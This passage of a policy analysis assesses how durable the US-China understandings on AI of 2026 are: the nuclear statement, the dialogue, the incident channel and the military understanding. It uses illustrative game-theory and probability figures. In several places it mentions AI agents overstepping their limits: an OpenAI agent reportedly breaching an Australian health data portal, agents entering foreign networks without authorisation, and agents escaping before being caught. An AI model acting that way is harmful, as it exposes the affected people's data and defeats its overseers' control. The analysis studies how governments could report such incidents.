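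The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The meeting would be their fourth since May and the first obvious occasion to explain what the guardrails are.

### How the understandings score

The table leaves out the joint guardrails, because there is nothing yet to test.

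| Test | Nuclear statement | Dialogue | Incident channel | Military understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments gain by staying in | Met | Met | Met | Unmet |
| Each can detect a breach | Unmet | Met | Unmet | Unmet |
| A suitable response exists | Unmet | Not applicable | Unmet | Unmet |
| It can survive political change | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| The public can see its terms | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
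| It has adequate exit terms | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unmet | Not applicable |

**Gain from staying in**

Neither president wants to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the nuclear statement requires them to give up almost nothing. The dialogue takes some officials' time, and the incident channel leaves each government free to decide what to report.

The military understanding is different because breaking it could help one side win a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

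The repeated game shows why a promise that holds in peacetime could fail when war looks likely. With the payoffs used earlier, a government complies only if the weight it puts on the future is at least 0.5. In peacetime that weight might be 0.95. If the government sees a 60% chance that war will end all cooperation by the next period, the weight falls to 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38. It would break the promise even if its rival found out within one period.

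Each government can see whether the other attends the dialogue, but not what happens inside the other's nuclear command system. Even with access, compliance with the military understanding would be hard to check, because an officer who approves a list of targets in five seconds is technically involved in the decision but may not have exercised any judgment.

A government would learn about an unreported AI incident only if it noticed the effects itself or somebody made them public. The Australian government, for example, said this year that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals.

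Neither government has announced what it would do if the other broke one of these commitments. The wronged government could respond by no longer sharing warnings through the incident channel, but that would put both countries at greater risk. The dialogue requires only attendance, so there is little to penalise.

**Political exposure.** The nuclear statement has remained in place since the president who made it left office, and in 2026 Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the same change of president. Its successor and the incident channel are based on summit announcements, and the military understanding is based on a television interview.

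**Visibility.** Anyone can read the one-sentence nuclear commitment and recognise a public renunciation of it. By contrast, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the dialogue met on schedule.

A political statement or a series of meetings hardly needs an exit clause, but an incident channel needs a promise to keep it open when relations are bad. The September announcements, as reported, include no such promise.

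### The suspension of 2022

China has cut channels like this before. On 5 August 2022, three days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States. It also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including work on climate change and illegal drugs.

One of the cancelled series of meetings dealt with safety at sea, under an agreement that the two countries had signed in 1998. China stopped attending the meetings without withdrawing from the agreement. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had a dedicated telephone link. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, fifteen months after the suspension.

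China acted similarly in July 2024, when it suspended new talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi still joined Biden in the statement on nuclear weapons. Such a statement requires no meetings, so a government can't suspend them in protest.

An incident channel is most valuable during a quarrel, when a government is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose quarrels keep the channel closed 10% of the time. If AI incidents were equally likely to look like attacks at all times, 10% of those that did would occur while the channel was closed. If they are five times as likely to look like attacks during those quarrels, the share rises to 36%.

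The two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). That could give them a second way to discuss an AI incident. But China cut military contacts first in 2022, so a civilian channel between technical bodies might be a better backup.

### Whether the bureaucracies can sustain a dialogue

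Asia Society puts more of the blame for weak channels on how the two governments organise their AI work. It argues that neither has an institution with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap".

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing frontier models. But companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence but less experience judging how models behave.

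Bessent leads the dialogue because it grew out of the trade talks he runs. The Treasury has no tradition of working on AI, and his staff is small. The White House's cyber office had also tried to lead on frontier models, but Trump has since replaced its director after a series of technology outages, according to KJZZ.

China divides work on AI among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. Asia Society finds that none of them has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The result is what Asia Society calls "a channel, not a process", in which the presidents can endorse cooperation but nobody on either side can set and enforce a technical threshold.

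Its main evidence is the failure of the Geneva dialogue, which it attributes to generalist diplomats and White House staff who lacked technical capacity and authority. MacCarthy and Schonander instead describe the American team as technical experts who faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. On either account, the talks did not have technical experts on both sides who could have continued the work.

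The two governments may also have wanted different things from those talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seems to have valued them partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, China would have a reason to stop attending when the relationship worsens.

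One failed dialogue is weak evidence for Asia Society's explanation. The Trump administration dropped other AI diplomacy that it inherited, so it might have dropped a well-staffed dialogue too. CAISI's history supports the more limited claim that a technical body can preserve expertise until leaders want to talk again. CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and survived the change of president under a new name.

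Asia Society suggests that the governments might start with the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Neither government wants that knowledge to spread, and the US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society considers cyber operations more sensitive because of American complaints about Chinese hacking and distillation, but the incident channel will probably have to deal with cyber incidents first.

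### What would keep the incident channel in use

Paul Triolo, the consultant who warned in July that Chinese retaliation could cause the talks to fail, told VOA that the channel could remain useful in times of tension. He thinks its durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

He thinks the most likely reason to use it is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. But a useful warning about such an agent might reveal what the model can do, which security flaw it exploited and how its developer lost control, all of which a rival could use.

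Suppose an American agent enters a Chinese network. If Washington says nothing, there is a 10% chance that China will treat the intrusion as an attack, which would do the United States 50 units of harm. A warning that removed this risk would be worth 5 units, so Washington should send it if the information it gives away is worth only 3. But if American officials expect the details to reach Chinese hackers, and estimate that harm at 8, they will not send it. The channel could then stay formally open for years without anyone using it for a serious incident.

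One remedy is to require very little in the first message, perhaps only the time, the affected networks, a contact and a statement that the intrusion was accidental. Technical details could wait until the developer had repaired the flaw. The recipient would still have to decide whether to believe the intrusion was accidental, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message.

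Triolo also thinks that both countries need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot share information about incidents it does not know about. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That is a sensible start, but it would exclude incidents in which an agent escaped and was caught before doing damage, which might be more useful as warnings.

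### The pressures on the understandings

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The presidents still met, which is some evidence that their understandings can survive a dispute over technology, though three days is too short to show how China will respond.

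Limits on buying chips may provoke Beijing less than limits on renting them. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Bessent said in November that there had been few orders because China wanted to build its own supply. Fudan University also cites American conditions, including a requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Renting chips requires no such shipment, and some Chinese developers depend on it, so the November rule could cause more anger as its effects appear.

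*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. That is less than four weeks after the Miami summit. If the truce lapses, Bessent will be responsible for both a tariff fight and the AI dialogue. The suspended technology pact between the United States and Britain shows how easily a trade dispute can stop technology cooperation, even between allies.

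The Republican losses in the November midterms do not directly threaten the understandings, because none of them needs approval from Congress. The new Congress, which meets in January, could make the incident channel more useful by requiring companies to report incidents. It could also anger Beijing with stricter chip laws. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thinks the losses give Trump a reason to seek sales for American farmers, which should make him reluctant to break off talks with China.

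At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day later he announced the joint guardrails, saying that the technology "may be too super". The two positions are compatible if he objects only to rules that many countries write together. But in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He changed his mind within two months and could change it back just as quickly.

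Both governments present the personal relationship between Trump and Xi as the foundation of relations between their countries. Bessent said that it now defines those relations, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the presidents' pattern of contact the "most valuable strategic asset" in the countries' relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

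The rapport between the two presidents helps in the short term. It probably explains why the Shenzhen meeting was not cancelled over the chip rule, and presidents who meet four times in a year can settle a quarrel before their officials cancel anything. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an understanding that depends on him has about two years left unless officials turn it into something his successor would find useful.

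### What is likely to last

The nuclear statement will probably last longest, because it requires so little of either government. The dialogue will probably continue in some form while Trump is in office, with interruptions, and then face the same danger that ended the Geneva talks. The incident channel may well formally exist by the time he leaves, but it is less likely that either government will have used it to report something embarrassing. The military understanding could go unchallenged for years because nobody can tell whether the two armies observe it.

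The two countries do not seem close to agreeing on more ambitious terms. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said September's limited results may be near the most the relationship can support. A Chinese expert quoted in AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* likewise calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on shared risks.

Even if all four understandings survive, that would be weak evidence of whether the two governments could keep a demanding agreement. They would probably keep a dialogue going whether or not they could, because it requires little of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they can keep a cap on training, and that the dialogue has a 90% chance of lasting five years if they can and an 80% chance if they can't. If the dialogue does last five years, the chance that they can keep a cap rises only to 22%.

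An act that a government has reason to avoid, such as reporting a serious incident the other side had not noticed, would be much better evidence. If governments able to keep a cap had a 50% chance of making such a report, and other governments had a 10% chance, one report would raise the estimated probability that the two governments could keep a cap from 20% to 56%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it is worth watching what the two governments do through the channel, as well as whether it remains open.

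| Event | How it would change the assessment |
|---|---|
| Both governments publish the same text on military decisions, with a definition of "major" | The understanding would become a commitment that others could cite |
| They name staff and a reporting threshold for the incident channel | The channel would be more likely to survive a change of president |
| One reports a serious incident that the other had not noticed | This would be the best sign that they can accept a cost for the sake of cooperation |
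| The dialogue meets during a quarrel over Taiwan, or after the trade truce lapses | It would have passed the test that military contacts failed in 2022 |
| Either government cancels a round because of chips, tariffs or Taiwan | A more demanding agreement would need much stronger protection from other disputes |
| An AI incident crosses the border and the affected government learns of it from the press | The channel would look unreliable in the situation it exists for |
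| The next American president keeps the dialogue after January 2029 | It would no longer depend on Trump's rapport with Xi |
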